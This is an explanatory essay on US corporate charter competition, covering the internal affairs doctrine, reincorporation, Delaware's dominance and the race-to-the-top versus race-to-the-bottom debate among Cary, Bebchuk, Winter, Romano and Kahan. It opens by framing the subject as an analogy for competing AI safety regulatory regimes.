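# What corporate charter competition shows about competing AI safety regimes

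## How American companies choose the law that governs them

A corporation in the United States begins with a charter, the legal document that creates it under one state's law. *Corporate Law Federalism in Historical Context*, which compares the United States with Canada, notes that the United States is the only developed nation never to have adopted a national corporation law. A company's founders may choose any state, even one where they will never have an office, and the company can switch to another state later. It pays the state a yearly fee, the franchise tax, for as long as it holds the charter, so states can earn revenue by attracting companies. Legal scholars have argued for fifty years about how this competition affects the law. One camp thinks it produces law that raises shareholder value, a race to the top. The other sees a race to the bottom, in which states favor the managers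 who choose where to incorporate, and shareholders are worse off.

People now ask the same question about AI safety, because American states, foreign governments and private bodies have all written or proposed rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. These rules differ in strictness, so a developer that dislikes one AI safety regime (a set of rules and the body that enforces them) might move to another, or threaten to, and a legislature that wants the jobs and tax revenue might weaken its rules in response. Alternatively, competing regimes might learn from one another and end up with better rules than any single government would have written. Both arguments predate AI, and Marcel Kahan (2023) observes in *The State of State Competition for Incorporations Revisited* that researchers in other fields treat charters as the model case of competition between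 regulators. How well the comparison applies to AI depends on how difficult or expensive it is for a company to leave a regime, who makes that choice, who is harmed by weak rules, and whether a national government intervenes.

### What the chartering state controls

The choice of state matters because of the internal affairs doctrine, the rule that relations among a company's shareholders, directors and officers follow the law of the state that chartered it, wherever it does business. Judges first stated the rule in the 1860s, according to *Dormancy and Delaware* (2026), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*. Nearly every corporation then operated in a single state, so the rule seemed obvious and caused little trouble. It remained in place after railways spread companies across the country.

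In one Delaware case, the choice of chartering state determined whether an investor could block a merger. Examen, a software company with a Delaware charter, had agreed to merge. VantagePoint, a venture capital firm, owned 83% of Examen's preferred shares and wanted that class to vote separately, which would have let it stop the deal. Under Delaware law all the shares voted together, and VantagePoint had only about 1.4 million of the 10.3 million votes. California law required a separate vote, and a California statute extended that law to companies chartered elsewhere if more than half of their business and more than half of their voting shares were in the state. In *VantagePoint Venture Partners 1996 v. Examen, Inc*, Justice Holland (2005) wrote for the Delaware Supreme Court that only the chartering state's law could determine the shareholders' voting rights. Part of the reasoning was that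 a company might meet California's test one year and fail it the next, leaving its directors and shareholders unsure which law bound them.

The doctrine covers most of the legal relationship between shareholders and managers: how directors win and lose their seats, how much care they owe the company, which mergers need a vote, who may inspect the books and who may sue. A change that looks technical can matter a great deal. For example, Texas now lets public companies require a minimum stake, of up to 3%, before shareholders can bring a derivative suit, which is a lawsuit on the company's behalf, typically against its own directors. Tesla adopted the maximum, which very few investors could meet alone. *Delaware and Texas Are Moving Toward India on Shareholder Rights* (Sautter and Baheti, 2026) puts the value of a 3% stake in Tesla at roughly $42 billion.

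Holland noted that the doctrine does not extend to contracts with third parties or to torts, which are civil wrongs, such as negligence, for which a victim can sue. A company that pollutes a river in Ohio, sells a faulty heater in Oregon or underpays its staff in Maine is subject to that state's law and to federal law, even if it is chartered in Delaware. *Dormancy and Delaware* describes how other branches of law came to provide the protection that employees and creditors had wanted and that a body of law centred on shareholders would not give them.

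Romano (2014) argues in *The Market for Corporate Law Redux* that corporate law has no significant spillovers, meaning harm or benefit to people outside the arrangement, because the managers and shareholders it governs are also the people it harms or benefits. In her view, spillovers therefore give no reason to hand corporate law to the national government. Much of the case for charter competition depends on the premise that they are insignificant.

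The doctrine's limits are less clear, particularly for takeovers. In 1982 the US Supreme Court struck down an Illinois takeover law that covered companies from other states if Illinois residents owned a tenth of the shares. Five years later it upheld an Indiana law that applied only to companies with Indiana charters. This allowed states to pass antitakeover statutes, which make it harder to buy a company against its managers' wishes, for the companies they charter. Congress has also put some subjects under federal law, including insider trading and company loans to officers. In 2026, however, the federal securities regulator was preparing to return oversight of shareholder proposals to the states, according to Law360's *Investors Wary Of State Shareholder Proposal Retrenchment*. In 2024 New York's highest court strongly presumed that the chartering state's law applies, though another state's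 interest could in principle overcome that presumption. The case concerned the betting company FanDuel, which had a Scottish charter and a New York headquarters, and the court applied Scots law.

### Moving a charter

Lawyers call a company's move from one state's law to another's a reincorporation. ExxonMobil, for example, has had its headquarters in Texas since 1989, but its charter came from New Jersey, where it registered in 1882 as Standard Oil. In March 2026, its board unanimously recommended reincorporating in Texas (The Texas Tribune, 2026).

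The board must first propose a reincorporation, because shareholders ordinarily cannot order one on their own. Shareholders then vote, and Kahan says approval generally requires a majority of all the shares entitled to vote. ExxonMobil's shareholders voted on its move to Texas on 27 May, with 71.3% in favour, according to Bloomberg Law's *Exxon Investors Approve Texas Redomicile Plan* (2026). Two leading proxy advisers, firms that advise big investors on how to vote, had recommended rejecting the move, according to Dang and Kumar's *Exxon Wins Shareholder Backing for Legal Move to Texas* (2026).

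After the vote, a company traditionally changes its state of incorporation through a merger. It sets up an empty subsidiary in the new state and merges into it. The subsidiary takes on all the company's assets and liabilities, and the shareholders now hold shares in the subsidiary. Many states also permit a conversion, in which the company files papers in both states and remains the same legal entity under the new state's law.

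Very little else happens when a company reincorporates. ExxonMobil told its shareholders that the move would not change its operations, management, strategy, assets or employees' locations. Reincorporating changes the statutes and precedents that govern the company's internal disputes, often the court that hears them, and the state that collects the fee. The exit cost, what a company gives up to leave a regime, is therefore small compared with the cost of moving a refinery or a research staff. Even so, companies do not move often. Kahan cites one count of 373 reincorporations by public companies from 1991 to 2001 and another of 607 from 1995 to 2013, both a little over thirty a year.

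Shareholders who approve a move also accept whatever the new state's law permits the company to do afterwards. ExxonMobil said it had no plans to adopt the optional Texas provisions that would reduce shareholders' rights, but it could change its plans and adopt some of them without a second shareholder vote. Sautter and Baheti point to a Texas rule that lets a board amend the bylaws on its own to require anyone who offers a shareholder proposal to have held $1 million of stock or 3% of the voting shares, whichever is less, for six months.

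### Who chooses, and what they want

A company first chooses its charter state before it sells shares to the public, when the people choosing have different incentives. They are usually a small group of founders, some early employees and perhaps a venture capital fund, and they are about to sell a large part of the company. If the state's law allows managers to enrich themselves at investors' expense, and if investors notice, the shares will sell for less and these owners will bear the loss. So they have a reason to choose law that protects investors. Scholars disagree about whether investors do notice.

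Once the company is public, the managers who control the board's agenda may own only a small share of it. Suppose a bidder offers 30% above the market price and plans to replace the chief executive. Shareholders would collect the premium, but the chief executive would lose their job. A law that helps managers fend off the bid gives them a private benefit, meaning one they don't share with other shareholders, so they may prefer it even if it makes the company worth less. Kahan adds that managers need less power to stop a good move than to carry out a bad one, because a bad move requires them to persuade the board and then win a vote, while they can stop a good one just by keeping the board from proposing it.

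A controlling shareholder, an owner with enough votes to direct the company and often its founder, worries less about takeovers than about lawsuits, because no one can take over the company without that person's consent. A controller who sells a private business to the public company, or negotiates a huge pay package with it, may have to defend the deal in court against minority shareholders, and so will value law that makes such suits hard to bring or win. The vote on a reincorporation is also a weak check if the controller holds most of the votes. Many of the companies that recently moved to Texas had a controlling shareholder. ExxonMobil did not, which is one reason the law firm Jones Day thought its vote result notable.

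### From New Jersey to Delaware

New Jersey was the first state to make a business of corporate charters, and its appeal to companies had little to do with the rules governing managers and shareholders. In the 1880s and 1890s, American industrialists wanted to merge with their competitors, but by 1890 twenty-seven states had antitrust provisions in their corporate or criminal statutes, many of which barred one corporation from owning another's stock. In 1889, after lobbying by a Wall Street lawyer named James B. Dill, New Jersey let its corporations buy stock in companies from other states. In 1896, a commission under Dill rewrote the state's entire corporation act, with no restriction on trusts or monopolies.

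*Corporate Law Federalism in Historical Context* reports that half of the industrial combinations formed between 1895 and 1904, and nearly 80% by value, had New Jersey charters. Revenue from chartering companies came to make up more than 60% of the state's tax revenue. Delaware passed a near copy of the New Jersey act in 1899 and charged less, but it attracted only thirteen of the major trusts because companies trusted New Jersey not to change its law.

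New Jersey lost this business after it tightened its rules on trusts. Its governor, Woodrow Wilson, ran for president in 1912 on a promise of stronger antitrust law, and Theodore Roosevelt mocked him for doing nothing about the trusts in his own state. After winning the election, and before leaving for Washington, Wilson asked the state legislature to act. In early 1913 it passed seven antitrust statutes, soon known as the "seven sisters". New charters in Delaware rose from 1,427 in 1912 to 5,747 in 1920, and the state's revenue from corporations grew ninefold, to about $1.6 million. New Jersey weakened the statutes in 1917, but the companies did not come back.

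Romano's premise that corporate law has no significant spillovers is at least plausible for the period she writes about, which begins in the 1960s. It would have been hard to defend in 1895, when companies sought New Jersey charters to escape rules that protected their customers and smaller competitors, most of whom lived in other states.

Delaware has kept the lead ever since, though the size of that lead depends on which companies are counted. More than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies by revenue, are incorporated in Delaware, as are nearly 70% of the US companies that went public in 2025, according to the Delaware Division of Corporations' *2025 Annual Report*. The share of newly public companies was 81.4% in 2024, according to the division's *2024 Annual Report*, and it fell amid a run of well-publicised departures from Delaware that Elon Musk's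 companies began. Delaware's share of all public companies is only about half, according to Kahan's 2023 account.

Delaware took in $1,846.5 million in taxes on business entities in the 2025 fiscal year, or $2,050.4 million including filing fees and similar charges. Roughly half a billion dollars of this comes from some 1.8 million limited liability companies and partnerships, which each owe a flat $300 a year, according to a guide to the tax by Spotlight Delaware (2026). The rest is mostly franchise tax from corporations. In May, Spotlight Delaware (2026) reported that the whole industry provides about a third of the state's budget, which helps Delaware do without a sales tax. The largest corporations pay at most $250,000 each, which a company of ExxonMobil's size would barely notice, but Delaware would struggle to replace the total it collects from so many companies.

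### Three questions in one debate

Scholars have usually argued about a single question, whether charter competition is a race to the top or to the bottom. Kahan thinks they have been having three debates at once. The first is over whether companies, when they have a choice, pick law that raises shareholder value, law that benefits managers, or something in between. This matters whenever states' laws differ, even if no state is trying to attract companies. The second is over which states compete. Everyone agrees that Delaware competes for charters, but scholars disagree about whether any other state makes a serious effort. The third is over whether a single federal corporate law would be better than what the states now offer.

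An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. Companies might choose sensibly, for example, even if local lobbyists wrote the laws they choose from. Kahan also suspects that the two sides of the first debate disagree less than they seem to. Lucian Bebchuk, the best-known contemporary critic of charter competition, thinks companies will accept a law that favours managers only if it does not reduce the company's value too much. Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, two of its early defenders, concede that managers regularly choose protection against hostile bids even though it lowers the company's value. The two sides may instead be divided over federal law, where Kahan finds the arguments least developed. He sees some weak reasons to expect that federal law would be better than the law of states that do not compete, and no clear answer on whether it would be better than Delaware's.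 If federal law turned out badly, though, companies would have no other American law to move to.

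## The case that competition harms shareholders

The modern argument against charter competition dates from 1974, when William Cary, a Columbia law professor who had chaired the federal Securities and Exchange Commission, published *Federalism and Corporate Law* in the *Yale Law Journal*. The article described a "race for the bottom, with Delaware in the lead", and proposed that Congress set minimum standards for companies in every state. By 2002 most corporate law scholars took the opposite view, according to Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell (2002) in *Does the Evidence Favor State Competition in Corporate Law?* Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell also criticize charter competition, but their case is narrower than Cary's and harder to answer.

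### Cary's reading of the Delaware cases

As evidence, Cary cited a series of Delaware decisions that he thought were too lenient toward directors and controlling shareholders. In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), a maker of electrical equipment and several of its employees had pleaded guilty to fixing prices with competitors, and shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice. The Delaware Supreme Court held that directors could trust their employees until they had reason to suspect wrongdoing, and had no duty to set up "a corporate system of espionage" before then.

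*Sinclair Oil v. Levien* (1971) concerned a parent company that owned about 97% of a Venezuelan subsidiary. Over seven years the subsidiary paid out $108 million in dividends, $38 million more than it earned. A minority shareholder complained that the parent had taken the money because it needed cash, leaving the subsidiary too little to grow. The court declined to examine whether the dividends were fair, because the minority had received its proportionate share. It deferred to the judgment of the subsidiary's directors, although the parent had chosen all of them.

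Cary thought Delaware's need for revenue explained both such decisions and the state's statutes. When the legislature ordered a revision of the corporation law in 1963, it noted that the state's favourable climate for companies was a leading source of revenue and that other states had passed new laws to compete. Cary added that Delaware's judges, legislators and corporate lawyers came from the same small circle. He concluded that the state's corporate law had no public policy left except to raise money.

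Neither case proves that the rule harmed shareholders. Searching for wrongdoing that no one suspects costs money, and court review of every dividend would make subsidiaries harder to run, so investors might well prefer the lenient rule. The revenue motive also doesn't fully explain why Delaware would favor managers. The state earns money when companies choose it, and if shareholders made that choice, it would earn most by protecting them. Cary also had to explain why companies would seek out law that harmed their owners, and where the race would stop. Kahan points out that if the race had reached the very bottom, managers would have taken all the shareholders' wealth, which the high value of American shares rules out.

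### Where Bebchuk expects competition to fail

Bebchuk (1992), in *Federalism and the Corporation*, explained why states competing for charters would favor managers without ignoring shareholders. A state that wants as many charters as possible has to please the people who decide where companies incorporate. Managers have a great deal of influence over that decision because the board has to initiate a move. Shareholders have some influence because they vote on the move and set the share price. The state therefore gives weight to both groups, but gives managers more than their small ownership would justify.

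On most questions this does no harm, because managers and shareholders want the same thing. Both gain from quick filing, judges who understand business, and clear rules on how to call a meeting. Bebchuk expects competition to supply these well. He expects it to fail on issues that he and his colleagues call "significantly redistributive", meaning that important interests of managers and shareholders conflict. States will tend to side with managers on these issues if managers gain a lot and shareholders lose too little to notice or resist.

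Takeover law is his main example, since a chief executive can lose their job in a bid that pays shareholders a premium. Protecting managers also does harm beyond the bids it defeats. Defenders of charter competition rely on the threat of a takeover to discipline managers, because a badly run company has a low share price and is cheap to buy. A state that shields managers from bids weakens one of the forces that should have kept its own law from favoring managers over shareholders.

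Self-dealing, in which a manager or controlling shareholder does business with the company, sets the two sides against each other even more directly. Suppose a founder owns 30% of a public company and sells it a private business for $100 million more than it is worth. The founder bears $30 million of the overpayment as a shareholder and gains the remaining $70 million at the other shareholders' expense. A law that makes the sale hard to challenge in court helps the founder keep that $70 million.

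Bebchuk's last category is rules that affect outsiders. Creditors want limits on dividends, so that enough money stays in the company to repay them. Shareholders of potential bidders want takeovers to be easy. Even if the target's managers and shareholders agreed completely, a state competing for their charter would have little reason to consider anyone else. This conflicts with Romano's premise that corporate law has no significant spillovers. The disagreement matters most for takeovers, where the target's charter state writes the rules and the bidder is always an outsider.

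Takeovers also pose a problem for those who think competition benefits shareholders. Easterbrook and Fischel doubted the value of takeover defences but presumed that state corporate law was efficient, even as states were permitting more and more of those defences. Bebchuk (2022), in *Competing Views on the Economic Structure of Corporate Law*, notes the tension between these positions. Supporters of competition have replied that it did not cause the antitakeover statutes and even rewarded the more moderate states, which is an empirical claim about where companies chose to incorporate.

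Competition for charters could harm shareholders even if Delaware is no worse for them than other states. Bebchuk and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that a Delaware charter benefits investors a little, on average. Delaware has a well-developed legal system, and its law carries network benefits, because wide use produces more precedents and more lawyers who know them. But every state that wants charters is under the same pressure to please managers. If competition lowered the value of companies in every state by 2%, and Delaware's courts restored half a percent, a company would become more valuable by moving to Delaware, but its shareholders would still be worse off than without the competition.

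Judging the competition requires comparing today's law with the law states would write if they were not competing in this way, which no one can observe. This makes the theory hard to refute with evidence that Delaware companies do well, but it also means that critics of the competition must give some reason to think the alternative would be better.

### A manager's choice in numbers

In a hypothetical example, a company is worth $10 billion and its chief executive owns 1% of it, a stake of $100 million. A new rule would make the chief executive harder to remove. It would cut the company's value by 1%, or $100 million, and give the chief executive private benefits worth $5 million, mostly from a longer and safer career.

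Suppose a rule gives a chief executive who owns 1% of the company a private gain of $5 million but lowers the company's value by $100 million. The chief executive's shares would fall by $1 million, for a net gain of $4 million, while the other shareholders would lose $99 million. With the same stake and private gain, the chief executive would favour any rule that costs the company less than $500 million. The company would have to raise the stake to 5% to make the chief executive indifferent to a rule that costs it $100 million.

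The state is in a similar position. It bears none of the $100 million loss, and the franchise tax gives it a small, steady incentive to keep the chief executive content. Across hundreds of companies, these incentives add up to a large one.

Some chief executives would choose differently. Kahan observes that the value of protection depends on how long the manager expects to stay. If the chief executive in this example planned to retire in a year, the private gain might be only $500,000, less than the $1 million loss on the shares, and they would oppose the rule. A manager with a large block of shares may have a longer horizon and can profit from the rule even after leaving, because a buyer will pay more for the block if the law lets its owner extract private benefits.

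Now suppose the company has to move to another state to obtain the rule. The chief executive persuades the board to propose the move, but the move also needs the votes of a majority of all the shares, and the chief executive has 1% of them. Shareholders who understood the proposal would reject it, but critics of charter competition have answered that many would not understand it. A person with $20,000 of stock would lose $200 and could not expect their vote to change the result, so reading a long legal document about the corporate law of two states would hardly be worth their time.

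### How a useful reform carries a harmful rule

Managers have another way to win the vote, and it works even if every shareholder is well informed. Suppose the new state also offers a useful reform, such as a faster court, that would raise the company's value by 1.5%, or $150 million. When the board proposes the move, shareholders can accept both the reform and the harmful rule, or get neither.

| What the company adopts | Change in company value | Change in value of the manager's shares | Manager's private gain | Manager's total gain | Other shareholders' gain or loss |
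|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful rule alone | −$100m | −$1m | $5m | $4m | −$99m |
| Useful reform alone | +$150m | +$1.5m | $0 | $1.5m | +$148.5m |
| Both together | +$50m | +$0.5m | $5m | $5.5m | +$49.5m |

A shareholder who compares the package with the status quo should vote for it, since it will make the company worth $50 million more. The other shareholders would have gained three times as much from the reform alone, but no one has offered them that choice. The manager prefers the package to the reform alone because the harmful rule is worth $4 million to the manager.

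Shareholders could in principle hold out for a better offer. The manager would gain $1.5 million from the reform alone, so a board that lost the vote would have some reason to propose that by itself. A single large owner might bargain this way, but thousands of separate shareholders cannot easily do so, because they can only vote yes or no, and each would be giving up a certain gain in the hope of a better one.

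*Bundling and Entrenchment* (Bebchuk and Kamar, 2010), a study of 393 mergers of public companies, found that managers had similarly used mergers to bring in antitakeover defences that shareholders would probably have rejected in a separate vote. Shareholders who wanted the merger had to accept the defence along with it. The study concerned provisions in companies' own charters, so it does not show how often a change of state has the same effect.

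Reincorporation does lend itself to bundling, though, because shareholders cast one vote on a state's whole body of corporate law. A company cannot take Delaware's judges without its takeover law, or move to Texas for some of its statutes and refuse the others. Managers have to assemble the bundle themselves when they propose a charter amendment, but in a reincorporation a legislature has already done it for them.

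A manager who could choose freely among such packages would seek the most private benefit that shareholders would tolerate. In the example, the manager could add harmful provisions costing almost $150 million and an informed shareholder would still vote yes. Kahan calls a version of this process a "crawl upwards". Each move raises the company's value, perhaps only slightly, and managers take as much of the remaining gain as they can. So the critics' theory could be right even if a company's share price rises when it moves.

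### Investors who vote with advice

Much of this debate took shape when critics could think of the typical shareholder as an individual with a few shares and no time. Kahan thinks the argument from shareholder ignorance has since lost much of its force, because mutual funds and pension funds hold much larger stakes than individuals do. A fund with 8% of the company in the example would lose $8 million from the harmful rule, enough to justify spending a good deal on legal research. Funds also own shares in many companies that put similar questions to a vote, so they can reuse their research, and they can share its cost by hiring proxy advisers. Kahan doubts that such investors regularly approve moves that make companies less valuable.

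Bebchuk's own paper on why companies adopt strong takeover defences supports this reply. Bebchuk observes that shareholders systematically reject such defences when a company is already public, so they evidently notice these proposals and can stop them. Kahan adds that investors have opposed some takeover defences but have not widely opposed reincorporations, and infers that managers have limited power to push through harmful moves. Boards have also become more independent over the past forty years, so a chief executive may fail to get a harmful proposal to a vote. However, the lack of opposition to reincorporations is weaker evidence than the rejected defences, because informed shareholders would also approve a bundle that left them slightly better off.

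Kahan is equally unpersuaded by the critics on companies that are about to go public. The critics would have to show that investors systematically overpay for companies governed by law that favours managers, and in Kahan's view no one has given a convincing reason why they would. The state of incorporation is public, and many companies share the same few bodies of law, so the market ought to price those laws fairly well. But this doesn't explain why, as Bebchuk notes, companies go public with the same strong defences that shareholders later vote down.

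Bebchuk's stronger argument is about the years after a company goes public. A company may stay public for decades, and as its circumstances and the law change, a charter that suited it at the start can become a bad one. If a legislature passes the harmful rule during that time, the rule can take effect without a shareholder vote. Shareholders might want to move the company to a state without the rule and recover the $100 million, but only the board can propose the move. The chief executive would gain $1 million on their shares but lose $5 million in private benefits, so they have good reason to keep the proposal off the agenda, and expert advice can't help investors if they never get to vote.

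The reply about institutional investors therefore weakens the claim that shareholders approve bad moves by mistake. But managers can still block good moves and bundle good law with bad, and institutional investors offer little protection where a controlling shareholder has most of the votes. How much damage this does depends on how often boards block or bundle in practice, which can't be determined from the theory.

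To limit the board's power over the agenda, Bebchuk has proposed a federal rule that would let a public company's shareholders change its state of incorporation without the board's consent. In the example, they could then move the company out of the state that had passed the harmful rule, or into one that offered the useful reform without the harmful rule, if such a state existed. Bebchuk argues that even defenders of charter competition have no good reason to object, because companies could still choose among the states. Creditors, bidders and other outsiders would still have no vote.

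## The case that competition serves shareholders

In 1977, Ralph Winter, a law professor who later became a federal appeals judge, published a reply to Cary's 1974 article in the *Journal of Legal Studies*. He agreed with Cary that states compete for charters and that companies incorporate where they like the law. But as Romano tells it, Cary had missed that a manager who chooses bad law then has to run a company under it while competing with companies that may have chosen better law.

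### Winter's reply to Cary

Suppose a state's law makes it easy for managers to waste a company's money or take it for themselves. Companies chartered there will earn less for their shareholders, so investors will pay less for the shares. Each company must then sell a larger stake for every dollar it raises, so its capital costs more than its competitors' capital does. Eventually it may fail, and its creditors will replace the managers. Or a bidder may see that the company would be worth more under different managers, buy it cheaply and dismiss the current ones. Managers who foresee this will avoid chartering in such a state, and a state that wants their charters will have to offer law that protects shareholders.

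The argument assumes only that some investors price shares carefully and that managers want to keep their jobs, so it can hold even if managers are self-interested and small shareholders don't read statutes.

Winter's argument is much stronger for laws that allow outright plunder than for laws that cost shareholders a little. Pritchard (2009), in *London as Delaware?*, observes that every state forbids egregious self-dealing, and that Delaware's corporate code differs only slightly from the model act that many other states have adopted. Small differences in law probably make small differences in profit. The harmful rule in the earlier example cost a $10 billion company 1% of its value. A competitor with a 1% advantage is unlikely to bankrupt it, and no bidder would pay a 30% premium to recover 1%. Competitors chartered in states with the same rule would have no advantage at all.

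The cost of capital also matters only to a company that needs to raise capital. A mature business that pays for new factories out of its profits can go years without selling a share. Kahan accepts that markets push managers toward shareholders' interests, but points out that if markets did so perfectly, there would be little need for corporate law.

### The trouble with takeovers

Winter's argument depends heavily on takeovers, because a company that never needs to raise money can still face a hostile bid. But states have made takeovers harder. Bebchuk and Ferrell (1999) argue in *Federalism and Takeover Law* that the antitakeover statutes mattered less than the wide freedom states gave managers to use defensive tactics.

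Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel had defended charter competition but not takeover defences. Easterbrook became a federal appeals judge, and in 1989 he had to rule on a Wisconsin antitakeover statute. A bidder for Universal Foods, a Wisconsin company whose shares had traded at about $25, had offered $30.50 a share and gradually raised its offer to $38, 52% above the old price. Under the statute, anyone who bought 10% of a company without its board's prior approval had to wait three years before merging with it. The bidder's financing depended on a prompt merger, so the offer would fail unless the court struck the statute down.

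Easterbrook's opinion in *Amanda Acquisition Corporation v. Universal Foods Corporation* (1989) upheld Wisconsin's antitakeover law. He wrote that such laws injure shareholders, and cited event studies in which share prices fell when states passed them. But he found nothing in the Constitution or federal law to stop Wisconsin from passing a foolish law, and he expected competition to correct it, because states "cannot in the long run injure anyone but themselves". He reasoned that managers who want to raise money will incorporate where the rules suit investors, so a state that protects managers will lose new companies. He quoted Fischel's argument that investors can choose among many shares with the same risk and return, so nobody has to overpay for shares in a company governed by bad law. The entrepreneur bears the loss instead, and can avoid it by incorporating elsewhere.

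That did little to help the shareholders of Universal Foods, who lost a $38-a-share offer in the short run. Easterbrook conceded that "the long run takes time to arrive", but thought judges who tried to speed it up would often choose the wrong rules. He also thought they would weaken competition by making state laws more alike.

Romano defends charter competition differently, arguing that it didn't produce these statutes. Outside Delaware, their usual sponsor was a local company that faced or expected a hostile bid, and legislators worried that the bidder would close local offices and plants. Delaware charters so many companies, bidders as well as targets, that no single target has much influence over its legislature. By the time Delaware passed its own statute, more than twenty states had passed the type that the Supreme Court eventually upheld. Delaware's was also milder, because it let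 a bidder merge with the target at once if it acquired 85% of the shares not held by managers and employee stock plans.

This is a good answer about statutes, but Delaware's courts also allowed the poison pill. The pill dilutes a bidder whose stake grows too large by letting the other shareholders buy new stock cheaply. Pritchard thinks it leaves managers of Delaware companies largely immune to hostile bids, whatever the statute provides, and notes that bidders take over Delaware companies at the same low rate as companies incorporated elsewhere. If so, the takeover threat that Winter relied on is weak even in the state that competes hardest.

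A statute Pennsylvania passed in 1990 is better evidence for Winter. It was unusually harsh and could force a bidder to hand over short-term profits on the target's shares. Boards could opt out, and institutional investors pressed them to. The boards of almost three-quarters of the state's exchange-traded companies did so, according to a count by Romano that Kahan cites, and hardly any other state copied the law. Investors recognised a bad rule and managers gave it up. But a Pennsylvania board could reject this one rule and keep the rest of its charter. Wisconsin's statute had no opt-out, so a company that disliked it would have had to leave the state.

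### Founders who sell shares for the first time

The case for competition is strongest before a company goes public, when the people who choose its law are about to sell its shares. Suppose founders own all of a company worth $1 billion and plan to sell 60% of it. They could charter it in a state whose law lets managers take $20 million in private benefits, which would cost the company $50 million.

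If investors understand the rule, they will value the company at $950 million and pay $570 million for their 60%, instead of $600 million. The founders receive $30 million less from the sale, and the 40% they keep is worth $20 million less, so they bear the whole $50 million loss. Even if they stay on as managers and collect the private benefits, they are $30 million worse off than under the better law. The new investors lose nothing, since they paid what their shares are worth.

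The result changes if investors overlook some of the harm.

| Share of the harm that investors notice | Price paid for 60% | Investors' loss | Founders' loss after private benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $570m | $0 | $30m |
| Half | $585m | $15m | $15m |
| None | $600m | $30m | $0 |

In general, the founders will reject the rule if *B* < *L* × (1 − *s*(1 − *p*)), where *B* is their private benefit, *L* is the rule's cost to the company, *s* is the fraction of the company they sell and *p* is the fraction of the harm that investors notice. If investors notice all of the harm (*p* = 1), the right-hand side equals *L*, so the founders reject every rule that costs the company more than it gives them. If investors notice none of it (*p* = 0), the founders count only the loss on the shares they keep. In the example, they would then be indifferent to the rule if they sold 60% of the company,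 and would profit from it if they sold more.

So a lot depends on *p*. Bebchuk has suggested that rules protecting shareholders are likely to be new, and that investors may misprice new rules. Kahan replies that many new rules have favoured managers, including antitakeover laws and the poison pill, so it is hard to see why the errors would all favour one side.

Some evidence comes from the takeover defences that companies write into their charters before going public. Kahan describes a 2001 study in which Robert Daines and Michael Klausner compared companies backed by venture capital or buyout funds with other newly public companies. Only 6% of the companies had two classes of stock with different voting power, which can let a founder block any takeover, and such stock was rarer among those with fund backing. That is roughly what one would expect if investors pay less for shares when founders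 have strong protection. But about 43% had staggered boards, where only some directors face election each year, so a bidder can't replace them all at once. Companies with fund backing were no less likely to have them, although their chief executives owned much less of the company and the funds gain nothing from keeping a manager in place. Perhaps investors didn't pay less for shares in companies with staggered boards. Kahan thinks that might be because the effect of a staggered board on a company's value isn't clear.

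Investors can also pay less for shares in a company if its state seems likely to change its law for the worse after the sale. This gives founders a reason to look for a state that would find it hard to make such changes.

### Delaware's pledge

Romano built a theory of charter competition around this problem. She treats corporate law as a product that states sell and companies buy with their franchise tax. A company expects to rely on the law for decades, but the state can rewrite it at any time, as New Jersey did when it tightened its antitrust law in 1913. The state also enforces contracts, so a company it has let down may have no recourse.

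Delaware can't sign a binding promise never to do the same, but Romano argues that several features of the state work as a pledge. The most important is its dependence on the franchise tax, which supplied an average of 17% of its tax revenue from 1966 to 2000. Companies know how much Delaware would lose if they left. Romano calls the state "a hostage to its success". California could not make the same pledge, because the franchise tax would be a tiny part of such a large budget.

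Delaware has also invested in a Court of Chancery that specialises in corporate disputes, a Supreme Court that includes experienced business lawyers, and the large body of precedent the two courts have produced. These would lose most of their value if companies went elsewhere. The state constitution also requires a two-thirds vote in both houses of the legislature to change the corporation code. This rule comes from a provision of 1831, when each company needed its own act of the legislature, and only Iowa has a similar rule. Romano sees the two-thirds vote as protection against a reversal like New Jersey's, while dependence on the tax gives Delaware a reason to keep its law up to date.

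The pledge gives companies good reason to trust Delaware, but shareholders may not be the ones who benefit, since only a board can propose a move. Pritchard also admires Delaware's predictability, but thinks it predictably shields directors. He cites, for example, the Court of Chancery's refusal to hold Citigroup's directors liable for failing to monitor the bank's bets on risky mortgages. More recently, controlling shareholders have faced growing liability in Delaware, and Bainbridge (2025) finds that companies with such shareholders are the most likely to leave, although departures remain few compared with the number of new companies Delaware attracts. Without Winter's argument or the founders' incentives, Romano's theory doesn't explain why the law that companies want should also be good for investors.

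States' response to a crisis over directors' liability gives some support to Romano's view. In 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court held directors liable for approving a merger without learning enough about what their company was worth, at a time when liability insurance for directors was already becoming scarce and expensive. By 1987 thirty-five states had changed their codes to reduce directors' exposure. Indiana abolished liability for negligence outright. Delaware instead let each company's shareholders vote on whether to limit it, and most states followed Delaware. Romano argues that in a race to the bottom they would have copied Indiana. The vote perhaps constrained managers little, since shareholders approved the limits overwhelmingly, but institutional investors who were campaigning against takeover defences at the time did not campaign against the liability limits.

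### Two tests of the theory

In a 1985 article, Romano scored states on how responsive their corporate law was, based on how quickly and fully they adopted the legal innovations that reincorporating companies wanted. States that drew a larger share of their tax revenue from the franchise tax scored higher.

Kahan accepts the correlation but doubts that revenue explains it. Most states charged either a low flat fee or a tax on business done in the state, which a company owes wherever it holds its charter. Attracting more charters would have earned these states almost nothing, so they can hardly have updated their law for the money. Romano answers that even small sums may influence a legislature. Causation could also run the other way, since a state that modernises its law early may attract more companies and collect more tax from them. Cary could have accepted the finding too, because the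 score measures what moving companies wanted, and he would have said that managers decide what companies want.

A later study by Peter Molk, which Kahan summarises, comes closer to testing the pledge itself. It examines limited liability companies, which many private businesses choose over corporations for their flexibility. A Delaware Supreme Court decision had cast doubt on whether the managers of these companies owed their owners fiduciary duties, the legal obligations of care and loyalty, when the company's agreement did not mention them. The legislature quickly passed a statute confirming that they did. Molk found that the number of new limited liability companies in Delaware fell relative to new corporations, and that the statute did not reverse the decline. He interprets this as a sign that businesses had valued Delaware's commitment to reliable law and that the decision damaged that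 commitment.

If that is right, a state's reputation is easy to damage and a prompt correction may not restore it, which would make the pledge a serious one. But Molk measured a ratio, which would also have fallen if corporations had become more popular. Kahan also finds it odd that, for the ratio to fall, the damage must have been confined to limited liability companies, since the same court and legislature make the law for corporations. He thinks it unclear how far the result applies to public companies, which may take new legal advice and reconsider their state when they first sell shares.

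### New companies and existing ones

Bebchuk's broader objection to the argument from founders is that existing public companies far outnumber those going public in any year. A state that wants charters would therefore write its law for the managers of existing companies and give founders little weight.

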